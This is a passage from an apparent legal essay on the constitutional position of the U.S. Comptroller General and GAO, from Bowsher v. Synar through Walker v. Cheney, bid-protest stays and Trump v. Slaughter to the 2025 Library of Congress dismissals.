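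White argued mainly that *Chadha* undercut the majority's position. The legislative veto was invalid because one house had acted without the other and without the President, but a joint resolution must pass both houses and go to the President. The majority said that Congress may control the execution of a law only by passing a new one, and removal by joint resolution would be a new law. White added that Congress could always pass a joint resolution claiming to remove an officer, whether or not an earlier statute mentioned the possibility, and the courts might or might not uphold it. An earlier statute could not enlarge that power, and the 1921 Act restricted it by requiring a listed cause and a hearing.

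White argued that a President who was satisfied with a Comptroller General could veto his removal, and that overriding the veto would be harder than impeachment. Congress could put much more pressure on the Comptroller General by cutting his staff, salary or duties, which it clearly had the power to do. White called him "one of the most independent officers in the entire federal establishment".

Burger answered in a footnote that Congress could override the veto. This is true, but it doesn't address the argument that an override is also legislation. The three-judge panel had a better reply, distinguishing the chance that Congress might try to remove an officer from a statute in which Congress formally claims the power to do so. The panel thought a removal clause worked like an agency's published rule against some conduct, which affects people's behaviour at once, even before the agency punishes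 anyone.

White's argument about other forms of pressure can also support either side. Congress can cut any department's budget, yet nobody thinks this makes the Secretary of Defense an agent of Congress. If budget power doesn't have that effect, the majority had to explain why removal power does. It relied on the text of the Constitution, which gives Congress no power to remove officers except impeachment. White replied that the Constitution allows impeachment but never makes it the only way to remove an officer. Their disagreement came down largely to this point, and neither side had a text that settled it.

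### Whether fixing the cuts was execution

The Act's defenders called the Comptroller General's task essentially mechanical. Burger disagreed, because the Comptroller General had to use his own judgement on the facts and interpret the Act, as officers who carry out statutes typically do. The Act also forbade the President to alter the result, and Burger wrote that the Comptroller General in effect commanded the President.

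Stevens explained that estimating the deficit took judgement because it meant forecasting unemployment, interest rates and the finances of a huge bureaucracy. The Act also provided for the Comptroller General to disagree with the two budget offices, which he could hardly do if he were only adding up their figures.

Even so, the majority defined execution very broadly. A GAO lawyer who advises a committee that a department has misspent its money interprets a statute and judges facts. Justice Harry Blackmun, also dissenting, noted that the same reasoning would cover some of the office's oldest duties, such as approving payment warrants, settling claims and ruling conclusively on whether a payment was lawful. White thought that on the majority's theory the removal clause had never been valid, because the Comptroller General had held executive powers from the beginning.

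The opinion makes most sense if it mattered that the report was binding. The GAO interprets statutes in its audits, but departments can ignore its conclusions, and *Buckley* had allowed people chosen by Congress to investigate and inform. Burger did not say whether a task must involve judgement, interpretation and binding effect to count as execution, or whether one of them is enough. He also didn't have to decide about a task that bound others but required no judgement, such as certifying a meter reading. His stress on the command to the President suggests he would have regarded it as execution too.

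### Stevens and the rules for making law

Stevens, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought the label "executive" did not help. The majority called the report executive work when the Comptroller General wrote it, but Stevens reasoned that everyone would call it legislative if Congress adopted the same figures by joint resolution. He compared such powers to a chameleon that takes on the colour of the office holding them.

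Stevens began with the Comptroller General's statutory duties. Of five duties to investigate public spending, four mention Congress or its committees. The Comptroller General must also help committees set goals for programmes and evaluate them, and he can lend them staff for up to a year. To Stevens this made him an agent of Congress, regardless of who could dismiss him. Stevens then argued that Congress could not let its agent make policy that binds the nation, because it would escape the requirement in Article I that both houses vote and the President have a chance to veto. In his view, Congress may leave such decisions to an executive department or an independent commission because it then gives up some of its own power, which it does not do when it leaves them to its own agent.

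Stevens's approach would restrict Congress in different ways from the majority's. He would have found the Act invalid even if Congress had repealed the removal clause. He mentioned the Congressional Research Service, which by statute has complete independence in its research, and expected few people to think that it could order budget cuts. He had little objection to minor executive work done for Congress itself. The Capitol Police can arrest people, the Architect looks after buildings, and the Librarian has custody of books, but none of this makes national policy. He thought that many of the Comptroller General's existing functions might not make national policy either.

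White objected that reporting to Congress does not make an official its agent. The FTC reports to Congress, and the Constitution requires the President to give it information. Blackmun added that the President appoints the Comptroller General, unlike the director of CBO. Stevens had already observed that the President also appointed the Librarian of Congress and, at that time, the Architect of the Capitol. Stevens's argument was stronger when he described the GAO as close to a permanent staff for Congress, since the FTC regulates businesses and the GAO mostly does not. The weak point in his argument is the phrase "make policy". The three-judge panel had found that the Comptroller General made only estimates, not policy judgements. If that is right, Stevens was treating a forecast as policy because so much money depended on it.

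### Which statute should fall

Blackmun thought that direct participation by Congress in removing an executive officer, other than by impeachment, might well be unconstitutional. But this meant only that the 1921 law letting Congress remove the Comptroller General could not operate together with the 1985 law letting him set the budget cuts. A court could resolve the conflict by invalidating either the removal clause, which would let the automatic cuts continue, or the Comptroller General's budget power, which would stop them.

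The choice of remedy therefore decided what happened to the Act. The Senate and House leaders who defended the Act told the Supreme Court that, if the Court had to strike down one provision, Congress would rather lose its power to remove the Comptroller General. This is unusual evidence of what a legislature wants, although the leaders of 1986 could not speak for the Congress of 1921, which created that power.

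The three-judge panel had struck the budget power partly because courts normally set aside the law that injures the person suing, and the budget power had cost the retirees their increases. Blackmun answered that the outcome would then depend on who sued first. If Bowsher had sued fifteen minutes before Synar, asking the court to declare the removal clause invalid, the Act would have survived. Blackmun wanted judges to strike the provision whose loss would least disturb Congress's aims, and he cited *Glidden Co. v. Zdanok* (1962), in which the justices had taken that approach to two incompatible laws about specialised courts. He had no doubt that the provision to strike here was the removal clause, which nobody had ever used and which had been almost forgotten until the lawsuit.

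The panel's other reason was that the House had wanted the Comptroller General as a safeguard against OMB. It doubted that Congress would have passed the Act if Congress had been unable to remove him, and doubted it even more if the President could have done so. Blackmun replied that the debates of 1985 never mentioned the removal clause. Members had praised the Comptroller General's independence from both Congress and the President.

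Burger declined to weigh the two statutes against each other. The Act contained a fallback procedure for use if a court invalidated "any of the reporting procedures" in the main one, and he took this as showing what Congress wanted. Blackmun had the stronger argument, because the fallback clause set out what would happen after a court struck down the main procedure and did not address whether a court should strike it down to save the removal clause.

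Burger's other, more substantial concern was that without the removal clause, the Comptroller General might become subservient to the executive branch, which would alter every other job Congress had given him since 1921. Bowsher's own lawyer had suggested at the hearing that the President might then be able to remove him. Blackmun saw no reason why this should follow, as the law stood in 1986. After *Slaughter* it looks much more likely, because an officer who executes the law and whom Congress cannot remove would probably have to answer to the President. If Blackmun had won, the Comptroller General might have kept the budget power and later lost his protection from dismissal by the President.

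The opinions also lead to different answers if Congress had given up its removal power before anyone sued:

| Opinion | Justices | Could the Comptroller General then have fixed the cuts? |
|---|---|---|
| Burger | 5 | Left undecided |
| Stevens | 2 | No, because he would still have been an agent of Congress |
| White | 1 | Yes, and he could do so anyway |
| Blackmun | 1 | Yes |

### The fallback and the 1987 repair

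Under the fallback, which gave the Comptroller General no role, the directors of OMB and CBO sent their joint report to a temporary committee of all members of the House and Senate budget committees. The committee had five days to put the report's contents into a joint resolution, which both houses then had to vote on without amendments. If the resolution passed and the President signed it, he issued a sequestration order based on it.

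The procedure satisfied the Constitution because it was ordinary lawmaking on a fast timetable. But it ended the automatic cuts that had made the Act attractive to its supporters, because a majority in each house now had to vote for them.

The Supreme Court postponed the effect of its judgement for up to 60 days so that Congress could use the fallback. Congress passed a joint resolution reaffirming the cuts for fiscal 1986, and Reagan signed it on 31 July. The $11.7 billion in cuts remained in force, and the retirees whose union had won the case did not get that year's increases. The Act had no automatic trigger for later years until Congress repaired it.

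Congress repaired the 1985 act with the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Reaffirmation Act, which became law on 29 September 1987. The new act made the director of OMB, whom the President can dismiss, responsible for the final estimate. CBO still prepared an advisory report, and OMB had to consider its figures and explain any differences, much as the Comptroller General had been required to do with both offices' figures. Congress also moved the target date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993, and it did not change the clause on removing the Comptroller General.

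The House had brought in the Comptroller General because it did not trust OMB, but the revised Act gave OMB the decision. *Bowsher* would not have prevented Congress from trying a new independent commission instead, with members the President could remove only for cause. Deficits stayed large under the revised Act, and Congress replaced the fixed targets in 1990, so the Act's supporters gained little from the revision.

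The 1985 Act also required the Comptroller General to report to Congress on whether the President's order complied with the law, and this duty did not depend on the power that the Court took away. The GAO delivered its compliance report for fiscal 1986 on 31 March 1986, while the appeal was pending. To prepare it, the GAO interpreted the Act and checked the figures, as Bowsher had done when he fixed the cuts, but the President did not have to change anything in response.

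### The rule and what the Court left open

In *Bowsher*, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give an officer the power to execute a law if Congress can remove that officer by any means other than impeachment. The rule applies even if the officer is not a member of Congress and was not chosen by it. It also applies when Congress needs a cause for removal, when the President can veto the removal, and when there is no evidence that anyone has pressured the officer. The rule applies to each power separately, so the Comptroller General lost the budget power but kept his office, his term and his other duties.

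The Court did not hold that everyone who executes the law must be removable by the President at will. The Reagan administration had urged that view, but Burger wrote in a footnote that the case cast no doubt on the independent agencies. The Court left the removal clause in place, so Congress can still remove a Comptroller General by joint resolution. It did not say whether a Comptroller General could challenge his removal in court. It also left open whether Congress could give executive power to a legislative-branch body whose head it could remove only by impeachment. Stevens would have said no if the body was in substance an agent of Congress, but he spoke for only two justices.

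The largest gap concerned the Comptroller General's other powers, several of which Burger listed in another footnote without deciding whether they were executive. By 1986 Congress had authorised the Comptroller General to sue for the release of money that a President was withholding, to impose civil penalties under an energy law and to review bid protests, which are complaints by losing bidders for federal contracts. It had also given him seats on the boards that oversaw federal loans to the carmaker Chrysler and the reorganisation of bankrupt railways.

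## What the GAO could still do after 1986

The Supreme Court took one power from the Comptroller General in 1986 and did not rule on the others. Congress kept most of them in law, so the GAO went on auditing departments, demanding records, hearing bid protests and advising officials on whether payments were lawful. But departments had a new argument for resisting the GAO, because the Court had called the Comptroller General subservient to Congress.

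### Audits and programme reviews

The U.S. Code requires the Comptroller General to audit the financial transactions of every federal agency unless another law provides otherwise, and it leaves the choice of procedures to the GAO. Another section of the Code, 712, covers investigations of "all matters" related to the use of public money.

Congress added programme reviews in 1970. If the army buys 500 lorries, an audit checks whether it received all 500 at the agreed price, while a review under section 717 checks whether the lorries got supplies to the troops any faster. The Comptroller General must carry out a review if either house orders one or a committee responsible for the programme requests one, and can also start one unprompted. By May 2025 the GAO had about 50 open reviews involving the President's budget office (OMB), according to a letter from that office (OMB, 2025).

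When a GAO report makes recommendations to an agency, the agency's head has 60 days to tell Congress what the agency has done about them. A 2017 law, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2017), requires the reply to cover planned action as well, but the agency can reply that it plans none.

This work has a firm constitutional basis, because Congress could do it through its own committees, and *Buckley* had already allowed people chosen by Congress to investigate and inform. Even Vice President Dick Cheney, who fought the GAO in court in 2002, accepted that Congress had given the agency something like an accountant's power.

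Recent disputes have been about who can ask for a review. Section 717 mentions committees, but the GAO also takes requests from a committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. During the second Trump administration, some agencies have refused to cooperate with reviews because a ranking member requested them. The GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told staff there had been "some outright denials", according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. The agencies are right that a ranking member is not a committee, so section 717 does not require the GAO to act on a ranking member's request. But the Comptroller General can start a review without any request, so it is hard to see why a ranking member's letter would make one unlawful.

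### Demanding records

An auditor who can't see the records can't do much. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, section 716 of title 31, requires every agency to give the Comptroller General the information he needs about its work and finances. Since 1980 the GAO has also had a way to enforce this duty:

1. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General sends its head a demand letter, stating the legal authority and the reason for the inspection.
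2. The agency head has 20 days to describe what the agency is withholding and why.
3. If the GAO still cannot inspect the record, the Comptroller General may file a report with the President, the director of OMB, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress.
4. After another 20 days the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington, using a lawyer of his own choice. The court can punish an agency head who disobeys its order for contempt.

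The GAO cannot sue if the record relates to activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or if a statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to the GAO. The President or the director of OMB can also block a suit by certifying, within 20 days of the report, both that the record falls under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal deliberations or its exemption for law enforcement files, and that disclosure could be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government". Whoever certifies this must explain the reasons fully in writing and cannot delegate the decision.

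The GAO uses a separate procedure for private companies and others outside the government. If it has a right to their records by law or agreement, it can issue a subpoena and go to court to enforce it.

For two decades the GAO used section 716 only as a threat. In November 2000 it sent demand letters to the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council for records on how the government approved United Nations peacekeeping operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* describes how they responded. The State Department rejected the demand but negotiated, and gave the GAO reasonable access. The Defense Department agreed to some access only after the GAO had filed its formal report, the last step before a suit. The National Security Council refused full access, and when the GAO filed its report, the director of OMB had to take responsibility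 for the refusal by certifying that disclosure could do substantial harm, which ended the matter.

### Walker v. Cheney

In January 2001 President George W. Bush set up a task force under Vice President Cheney to write a national energy policy. Two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, had heard that its staff were meeting privately with outsiders, including political donors, and asked the GAO to investigate. Cheney's office released some cost records and, later, the names of six staff members, but refused to name the people the task force had met.

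Comptroller General David Walker sent Cheney a demand letter in July. He soon dropped his request for the minutes of meetings, but still wanted to know who had attended, how the task force chose whom to invite, and what it had cost. He filed the formal report in August, and neither Bush nor the director of OMB certified that the records had to stay secret. Walker delayed after the attacks of 11 September, then sued on 22 February 2002, becoming the first Comptroller General to sue the executive branch for records.

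*Walker v. Cheney* (2002), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out the arguments on both sides. Walker relied on section 712, arguing that the task force had used public money even if it only made phone calls and took up the time of salaried officials. Cheney replied that this reading would put everything a President does within the GAO's reach, and that Congress would then have had no reason to add programme reviews in 1970. He argued that section 717 did not apply either, because it covers programmes carried out "under existing law", whereas the President had created this task force under his own constitutional power to ask his officers for advice. Walker answered that the executive could have stopped the suit by certifying the records or claiming executive privilege, and had done neither.

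Cheney also argued that only the executive branch may go to court to enforce the law, so Congress could not let the Comptroller General sue. *Buckley* gives this some support, since the Court treated the decision to sue lawbreakers as execution of the law. But in a suit under section 716, the Comptroller General seeks only information, which Congress can also subpoena, and the suit leaves the department's programme unchanged. I think Walker had the better argument if one regards the suit as a way of investigating.

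 Judge John Bates did not have to choose between them.

Bates dismissed the suit on 9 December 2002 because Walker had no standing. Walker had no personal stake in the records, Bates wrote, since if he retired the next day his successor would inherit the claim. The GAO had been denied information that a statute entitled it to, but it wanted that information for Congress, and Bates cited *Bowsher* for the point that the Comptroller General is subservient to Congress and has no separate interest of his own. He thought any injury to Congress was too vague, because no committee had asked for the documents or issued a subpoena, and neither house had authorised the suit.

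*Bowsher* had now worked against the GAO twice. In 1986 the Comptroller General was too closely tied to Congress to decide the budget cuts, and in 2002 a later Comptroller General could not show that Congress supported his lawsuit.

Four senators who chaired committees or subcommittees had urged Walker to continue, but Bates noted that they had not signed as chairmen or used committee letterhead. The GAO (2003) called this a factual error, because the senators had since confirmed in writing that they were acting for their committees. It also complained that private citizens now had more power than the Comptroller General to enforce a right to information. Bates had already answered this in a footnote, distinguishing private people, who sue for themselves, from an official who sues for an institution. His distinction follows the Supreme Court's cases, but it gives the Comptroller General less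 power than a newspaper to sue for government information.

Walker decided in February 2003 not to appeal. The GAO said that a case would take years and that private groups were already suing for much of the same information. Those groups also lost, in 2005. In *Statement of Barbara Comstock*, Comstock (2003) welcomed the end of the suit on behalf of the Justice Department and said that the ruling protected the President's right to an independent decision-making process. In August the GAO (2003) published what it had learned about the task force and said that Cheney's refusal had "substantially limited our analysis".

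The GAO also became more cautious about suing. According to a speech in the Congressional Record (2003), Walker said the GAO would want the support of at least one full committee before suing again. Because the majority party chairs the committees, this made a suit unlikely whenever the President's party controlled both houses.

Congress tried to repair the damage in 2017. Bates had written that a general permission to sue, granted 22 years before his ruling, was little evidence that the Congress then sitting wanted this suit. The 2017 law requires courts to recognise the permission as continuing until Congress repeals it. Representative William Lacy Clay told the House that the bill would explicitly give the GAO standing.

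The 2017 law may not be enough to give the Comptroller General standing, because standing comes from the Constitution. In 1997 the Supreme Court turned away members of Congress even though a statute expressly allowed them to sue. But the 2017 law addresses one of Bates's main objections, and his ruling does not bind other judges. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, also held in 2020 that a House committee could sue to enforce its own subpoena. A Comptroller General with a committee's written support would have a better case than Walker did, though no court appears to have tested the new wording.

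In the meantime, agencies can refuse and wait. The GAO spent 18 months examining the access that teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting operation, had to computer systems at six agencies. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* reported in September 2026 that two of the agencies had not responded to the GAO's requests and three others had withheld answers, citing lawsuits or the nature of the information. The GAO could tell that the teams had access to more than 23 systems, but not how much access they had. It published the refusals and insisted on its statutory right to the records.

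### Bid protests and the pause on a contract

The GAO has heard protests from losing bidders since the 1920s, according to the Court of Federal Claims, but for decades it did so informally. An agency could sign the contract and let the winner start work while the GAO was still reviewing the protest, so a protester might win too late for the decision to matter.

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 introduced an automatic pause in work on a contract while the GAO considers a protest against the award. The pause can last as long as 100 days, according to the law firm Pillsbury. To trigger it under the current rules, a company has to protest within 10 days of the award or within 5 days of a required meeting at which the agency explains its decision, whichever is later, according to SmallGovCon's *Federal Circuit Refuses to Apply Stricter Injunctive Relief Test to GAO Stays*. The agency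 can override the pause if it finds in writing that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States, or that urgent and compelling circumstances don't allow it to wait. After considering the protest, the GAO can recommend a remedy, such as a new competition. The agency may decline to follow the recommendation, but the GAO reports that to Congress.

The Reagan administration objected from the start. The Justice Department's *Implementation of the Bid Protest Provisions of the Competition in Contracting Act* (1984) concluded that the Comptroller General, as an agent of the legislative branch, could not make an agency hold up a contract or pay a protester's legal costs. John Roberts, a young White House lawyer who would write the majority opinion in *Slaughter* 42 years later, explained the problem to his superior in a memo, *Constitutional Problems with the Competition in Contracting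 Act of 1984* (1984). He pointed out that a protest stopped the award until the Comptroller General decided it. In December OMB told agencies not to comply with either provision.

A sewer contract at the West Point military academy became the test case. Ameron, a contractor, bid $1,033,000, which was $222,000 less than the next lowest bid, from Spiniello. The Army Corps of Engineers rejected Ameron's bid as "nonresponsive", meaning that it did not meet the terms of the invitation, and gave the work to Spiniello. Ameron protested to the GAO and sued, but the Corps did not pause the work. In *Ameron, Inc. v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1985), Judge Harold Ackerman of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey decided that he could not review the rejection of the bid, but that the Corps had to stop work until the GAO had reviewed the protest. Members of Congress were also angry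 that the administration was ignoring a statute, and in June 1985 the administration agreed to obey the law while it appealed.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the pause early in 1986 on the theory that the Comptroller General was independent of both Congress and the President. *Bowsher* made that theory untenable a few months later, and the judges reheard the case and upheld the pause again in *Ameron, Inc. v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1987). According to LexPlug's summary of the case, they now reasoned that a temporary pause was incidental to Congress's power to investigate and did not take over a core executive function. In a separate opinion in *Ameron*, Judge Garth remarked that the lawyers had at first argued almost entirely about which branch the Comptroller General belonged to and had paid little attention to the pause itself.

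The pause on a contract under protest is the hardest of the GAO's surviving powers to square with *Bowsher*, because it binds an agency that has not agreed to it and delays a company that has won a contract. The Justice Department argued to the Supreme Court in its *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* that the pause let an agent of Congress intervene in the execution of the law. The best reply is that the statute, not the Comptroller General, imposes the pause when a company files a protest on time, and that the agency can lift it. That reply was weaker under the original Act, which let the Comptroller General prolong the pause by extending the deadline for a decision. Congress removed that power in 1988, and the case in which the department filed its brief ended that year without a ruling from the justices.

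By then a second appeals court had agreed with the Third Circuit. In March 1988 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld the Act in *Lear Siegler, Inc. v. Lehman*, a suit by a manufacturer that had lost a $5.1 million Navy contract. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the opinion. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Condemns Reagan Inaction on Contract Law* reports that the court also found the administration had acted in bad faith by "willfully and deliberately" refusing to enforce a law, and ordered it to pay the company's legal fees. The fee award is a doubtful precedent because a larger panel of the same court withdrew part of the opinion in 1989, according to a later decision on Wifcon, a website on federal contracting.

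Protesters who object to an override must go to court because the GAO cannot order an agency to resume the pause. Judge Francis Allegra of the Court of Federal Claims once stopped work on a contract because the agency's reasons for overriding the pause appeared arbitrary. In 2026 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, declined to make such challenges harder. Hopkins (2026), in *Federal Circuit Rejects Proposed Heightened Standard for Challenging CICA Stay Overrides*, calls the pause one of the most important protections available to contractors.

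The 1984 Act let the Comptroller General declare that a protester was entitled to legal costs. Congress eventually gave up that power, and since 1994 the GAO has only been able to recommend that the agency pay such costs.

### Legal decisions and the settlement of accounts

Before the Treasury pays a bill, a certifying official in the department has to confirm that the payment is lawful, and may have to repay the money personally if it isn't. An official who is unsure whether, say, a training budget can pay for a farewell dinner can ask the Comptroller General for a decision before certifying. The U.S. Code (2011) groups these rules with the settlement of accounts, in which the Comptroller General certifies the balance an official owes or is owed. The statute still makes that balance conclusive on the executive branch.

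These are the powers that Madison's Comptroller held in 1789, and they are hard to reconcile with *Bowsher*, because the Comptroller General interprets a spending law, applies it to the facts, and reaches a result that by statute binds a department. In 1991 the Justice Department concluded that Congress could not let the Comptroller General excuse certifying officials from repaying money, because that was an executive decision. The Justice Department treats the GAO's legal opinions as useful advice that the executive branch may reject.

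Suppose the GAO tells a certifying official that a payment would be illegal, and the Justice Department tells her that it would be lawful. She could legally owe the money if she pays, but she is likely to follow the Justice Department, because its lawyers would have to sue her to recover it. The GAO's decision still has some effect, since it gives members of Congress a reason to question the payment or cut the budget it came from, and a cautious official may not want the GAO to rule against her.

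In the mid-1990s, Congress also moved the settlement of many claims against the government from the GAO to the director of OMB, who distributed the task among the departments. Many of the people who now decide these claims work for the President, though Madison thought the officer deciding such claims might need some independence from him.

OMB went further in March 2026. Its director, Russell Vought, wrote in guidance quoted in POGO's *OMB's Latest Attempt to Sideline GAO* that agencies had "overly deferred" to outside bodies such as the GAO, whose views did not bind them. The Justice Department had long taken the same view of the law, so the guidance matters more as a change in how agencies are expected to treat the GAO's advice. The GAO has always depended on agencies taking that advice when they did not have to.

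### The airport board and the Election Commission

In all these areas the GAO finds facts, reports them and makes recommendations, but others decide. A department accepts or rejects the recommendation, a court enforces the pause, and Congress changes the law or the budget. Two later rulings concerned congressional bodies that had a larger part in decisions.

In October 1986, three months after *Bowsher*, Congress agreed to lease Washington's two federal airports, National and Dulles, to a regional authority created by Virginia and the District of Columbia. It required the authority to have a board of review of nine members of Congress, who could veto its budget, regulations and building plans. The members were supposed to serve as individual users of the airports. People living under the flight paths sued after the authority adopted a plan to expand National.

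The Supreme Court struck down the board in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), by six votes to three. Justice Stevens, now writing for the majority, found that the board acted as an agent of Congress even though the statute said its members served as individuals. He did not need to decide whether the veto was an executive or a legislative power, because an agent of Congress could not hold an executive power and Congress could use a legislative power only by passing a law. The opinion combined Burger's reasoning in *Bowsher* with Stevens's own. Justice White dissented again, arguing that the board's power came from the states and not from Congress.

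Congress replaced the airport board's veto with a power to make recommendations, which could delay the authority's decisions while Congress considered whether to block them. The D.C. Circuit struck down that power too in 1994. A bid protest to the GAO also causes delay, so delay alone cannot explain why the courts treated the two differently. One likely reason is that the board could object to a plan simply because it disliked it, whereas the GAO considers whether an agency followed contracting law.

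The D.C. Circuit took a strict view of congressional agents on executive bodies in *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1993). After *Buckley*, the President appointed the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission, but the secretary of the Senate and the clerk of the House kept nonvoting seats. When the commission sued the National Rifle Association's political fund over a contribution of more than $400,000, the fund argued that the commission's membership was unlawful. The commission said that the two officers only gave information and advice. The judges held that the "mere presence" of Congress's agents on a body with executive power was unconstitutional, reasoning that Congress must have put them there to have some influence. The commission removed the two officers and continued to operate. The Supreme Court never reviewed the ruling, because the commission had filed its appeal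 without the permission it needed from the Justice Department.

The GAO may therefore publish advice to the commission, but a GAO official could not sit with the commissioners and give the same advice while they decided a case. The Comptroller General once had a vote on the board that oversaw federal guarantees of private loans to Chrysler. Under the 1993 ruling, even a non-voting seat on a board like that would probably be unlawful.

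## Legislative-branch agencies in the removal cases of 2025 and 2026

After *Bowsher*, the courts mostly had to decide how much power Congress could give its own agents. In May 2025 President Trump raised the question of how much power the President has over those agents when he dismissed officials at the Library of Congress, an agency of Congress. The resulting lawsuit reached the Supreme Court while the justices were considering *Slaughter*, the FTC case. In *Slaughter* they overruled a 1935 precedent and commented briefly on agencies that work for Congress.

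### Humphrey's Executor and Trump v. Slaughter

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt wanted William Humphrey, a conservative whom Herbert Hoover had appointed, to leave the FTC. Humphrey refused to resign, so Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave none of the causes the FTC's statute required. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. Justice George Sutherland accepted that a President could dismiss "purely executive officers" at will, but thought the FTC did different work. It helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and it helped the courts by recommending remedies in antitrust suits. He called its cases against businesses partly "quasi-legislative" and partly "quasi-judicial". He believed that the commissioners held no executive power,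 and that Congress could therefore forbid the President to dismiss them without cause.

Congress later created dozens of commissions on the FTC's model, but the Court gradually abandoned Sutherland's description. It treated suing lawbreakers as an executive function in 1976, and filling in the details of a statute as one in 1983. In 1988 it conceded that even the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive "at least to some degree".

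In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. A district judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended the order and ruled against her 6–3 on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the only part of *Humphrey's* to survive was its observation that an agency with no executive power need not be subject to the President's removal power. The Court overruled whatever else remained of the case, if anything did.

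### What the majority wrote about Congress's own agencies

The FTC is not an agency of Congress, so the U.S. Supreme Court did not have to decide anything about the GAO or the Library. Several passages in its opinion still affect them, though some carry more legal weight than others.

Roberts cited *Bowsher* twice for its definition of execution. He first cited it to support the historical point that the Court had long regarded filling in a statute's details as executive work. He then applied the definition to the FTC's own tasks. That second use is part of the holding, because Slaughter could have lost only if those tasks were executive. Lower courts must therefore treat issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing for the government as executive power.

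Chief Justice Burger had used the definition in 1986 to keep a power away from an officer whom Congress could remove, and Roberts used it to put regulators under the President. Congress now can't give a task that meets the definition to its own agent, and an officer who does hold such a task must generally be removable by the President, with exceptions such as the Federal Reserve. Neither limit applies to a task outside the definition, so it matters a great deal whether auditing, testing and reporting fall within it.

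Roberts's assurance that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions is not part of the holding, since the FTC was not such an agency. He supported it by citing *Buckley* with the signal "cf.", which lawyers use for a source that supports a point only by analogy. He also wrote that Congress may not "foist" its agencies on the President, without explaining what would count as foisting. Nothing in the opinion questions the rights of access the GAO has had for decades, though a department might argue that any outside auditor with a legal right to enter its offices is being foisted on the President.

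Later in the opinion Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may count as helping Congress make laws. Five of the six justices in the majority joined this part of the opinion, and Justice Thomas did not. This passage is also a remark, but it is safer to rely on because it repeats what the Court had decided about the Federal Election Commission in *Buckley*. Roberts's examples of bodies that Congress has chartered without giving them executive power were the Boy Scouts, a society of florists and Georgetown University, none of which much resembles the GAO. In a separate opinion Justice Gorsuch wrote that Congress can of course "enlist experts to advise it in its work".

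However, Roberts also described investigative powers as quintessentially executive, and he listed the FTC's inquiries into whether businesses comply with the law alongside its enforcement. An agency of Congress therefore can't justify a task merely by calling it an investigation. Whether an inquiry is executive seems to depend on its purpose. An official who reads a company's files to tell a committee whether a statute is working helps Congress legislate, but she executes the statute if she reads them to decide whether to fine the company. The company might receive the same request for documents in either case, so a court would have to look at what the official could do with the information.

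### What the dissent found unclear

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, complained that the majority had refused to explain the limits of its theory. She asked why the Tax Court might keep its removal protections when the majority treated adjudication by agencies as executive, and how courts should treat bodies that mostly decide disputes but have a few other functions. She doubted that anyone could say how closely an agency must resemble the early national banks to share the Federal Reserve's exception, or what would happen if Congress gave such an agency new functions. She also asked whether Presidents could now dismiss lower officials and civil servants, who also hold some executive power. The Congressional Research Service likewise counts the treatment of inferior officers among the questions the Court left open.

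Several of the questions also apply to agencies of Congress, though none of these examples is one. The GAO and the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress, both advise Congress and have duties that affect people outside it. If one of those duties is executive, a court has to decide whether to take away the duty or the official's independence from the President.

Sotomayor suggested that if Congress had given the FTC too much power over the years, the Court could strike the excess powers and keep the commissioners' protection from removal. Roberts replied in a footnote that the Court's practice was to strike the invalid removal clause and leave the rest of the agency intact, as it had in 2010 and 2020. In *Bowsher*, however, the Court struck the power and left the removal clause in place.

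### The dismissals at the Library of Congress

President Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, in May 2025 and moved to install Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. The President appoints the Librarian with the Senate's consent, and no statute limits the President's power to dismiss a Librarian. Without such a limit, courts apply an old default rule that whoever appoints an officer may also remove that officer.

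Under the same default rule, the Librarian, not the President, may dismiss the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. Shira Perlmutter had been Register since 2020. On 9 May 2025, after receiving tens of thousands of comments, her office released an early version of a report on the use of copyrighted works to train generative AI. According to Mondaq's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-opens The Door On The Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* (2026), a legal commentary, the office concluded that collecting works into a training set, copying them during training and reproducing them from a model's memory would generally infringe copyright unless the developer had a licence or a defence.

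The main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The office thought that whether it applied would depend heavily on the facts. Training on a large and varied collection might qualify, especially for research or analysis, but a developer would have a weaker case if its model produced work that competed with the originals. The report did not bind any court or company, though a final version might persuade some judges. Many AI developers were defending lawsuits on this point.

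The administration moved to dismiss Perlmutter soon after the report appeared, and Blanche chose Paul Perkins, a Justice Department official, to replace her. She sued, arguing that only a properly appointed Librarian could dismiss her and that Blanche was not one. In the caption of the case, *Perlmutter v. Blanche*, he is "the person claiming to be acting Librarian of Congress". She had to show only that Blanche had not validly taken over Hayden's job, not that Hayden's dismissal was unlawful. That month the district judge refused to block her removal.

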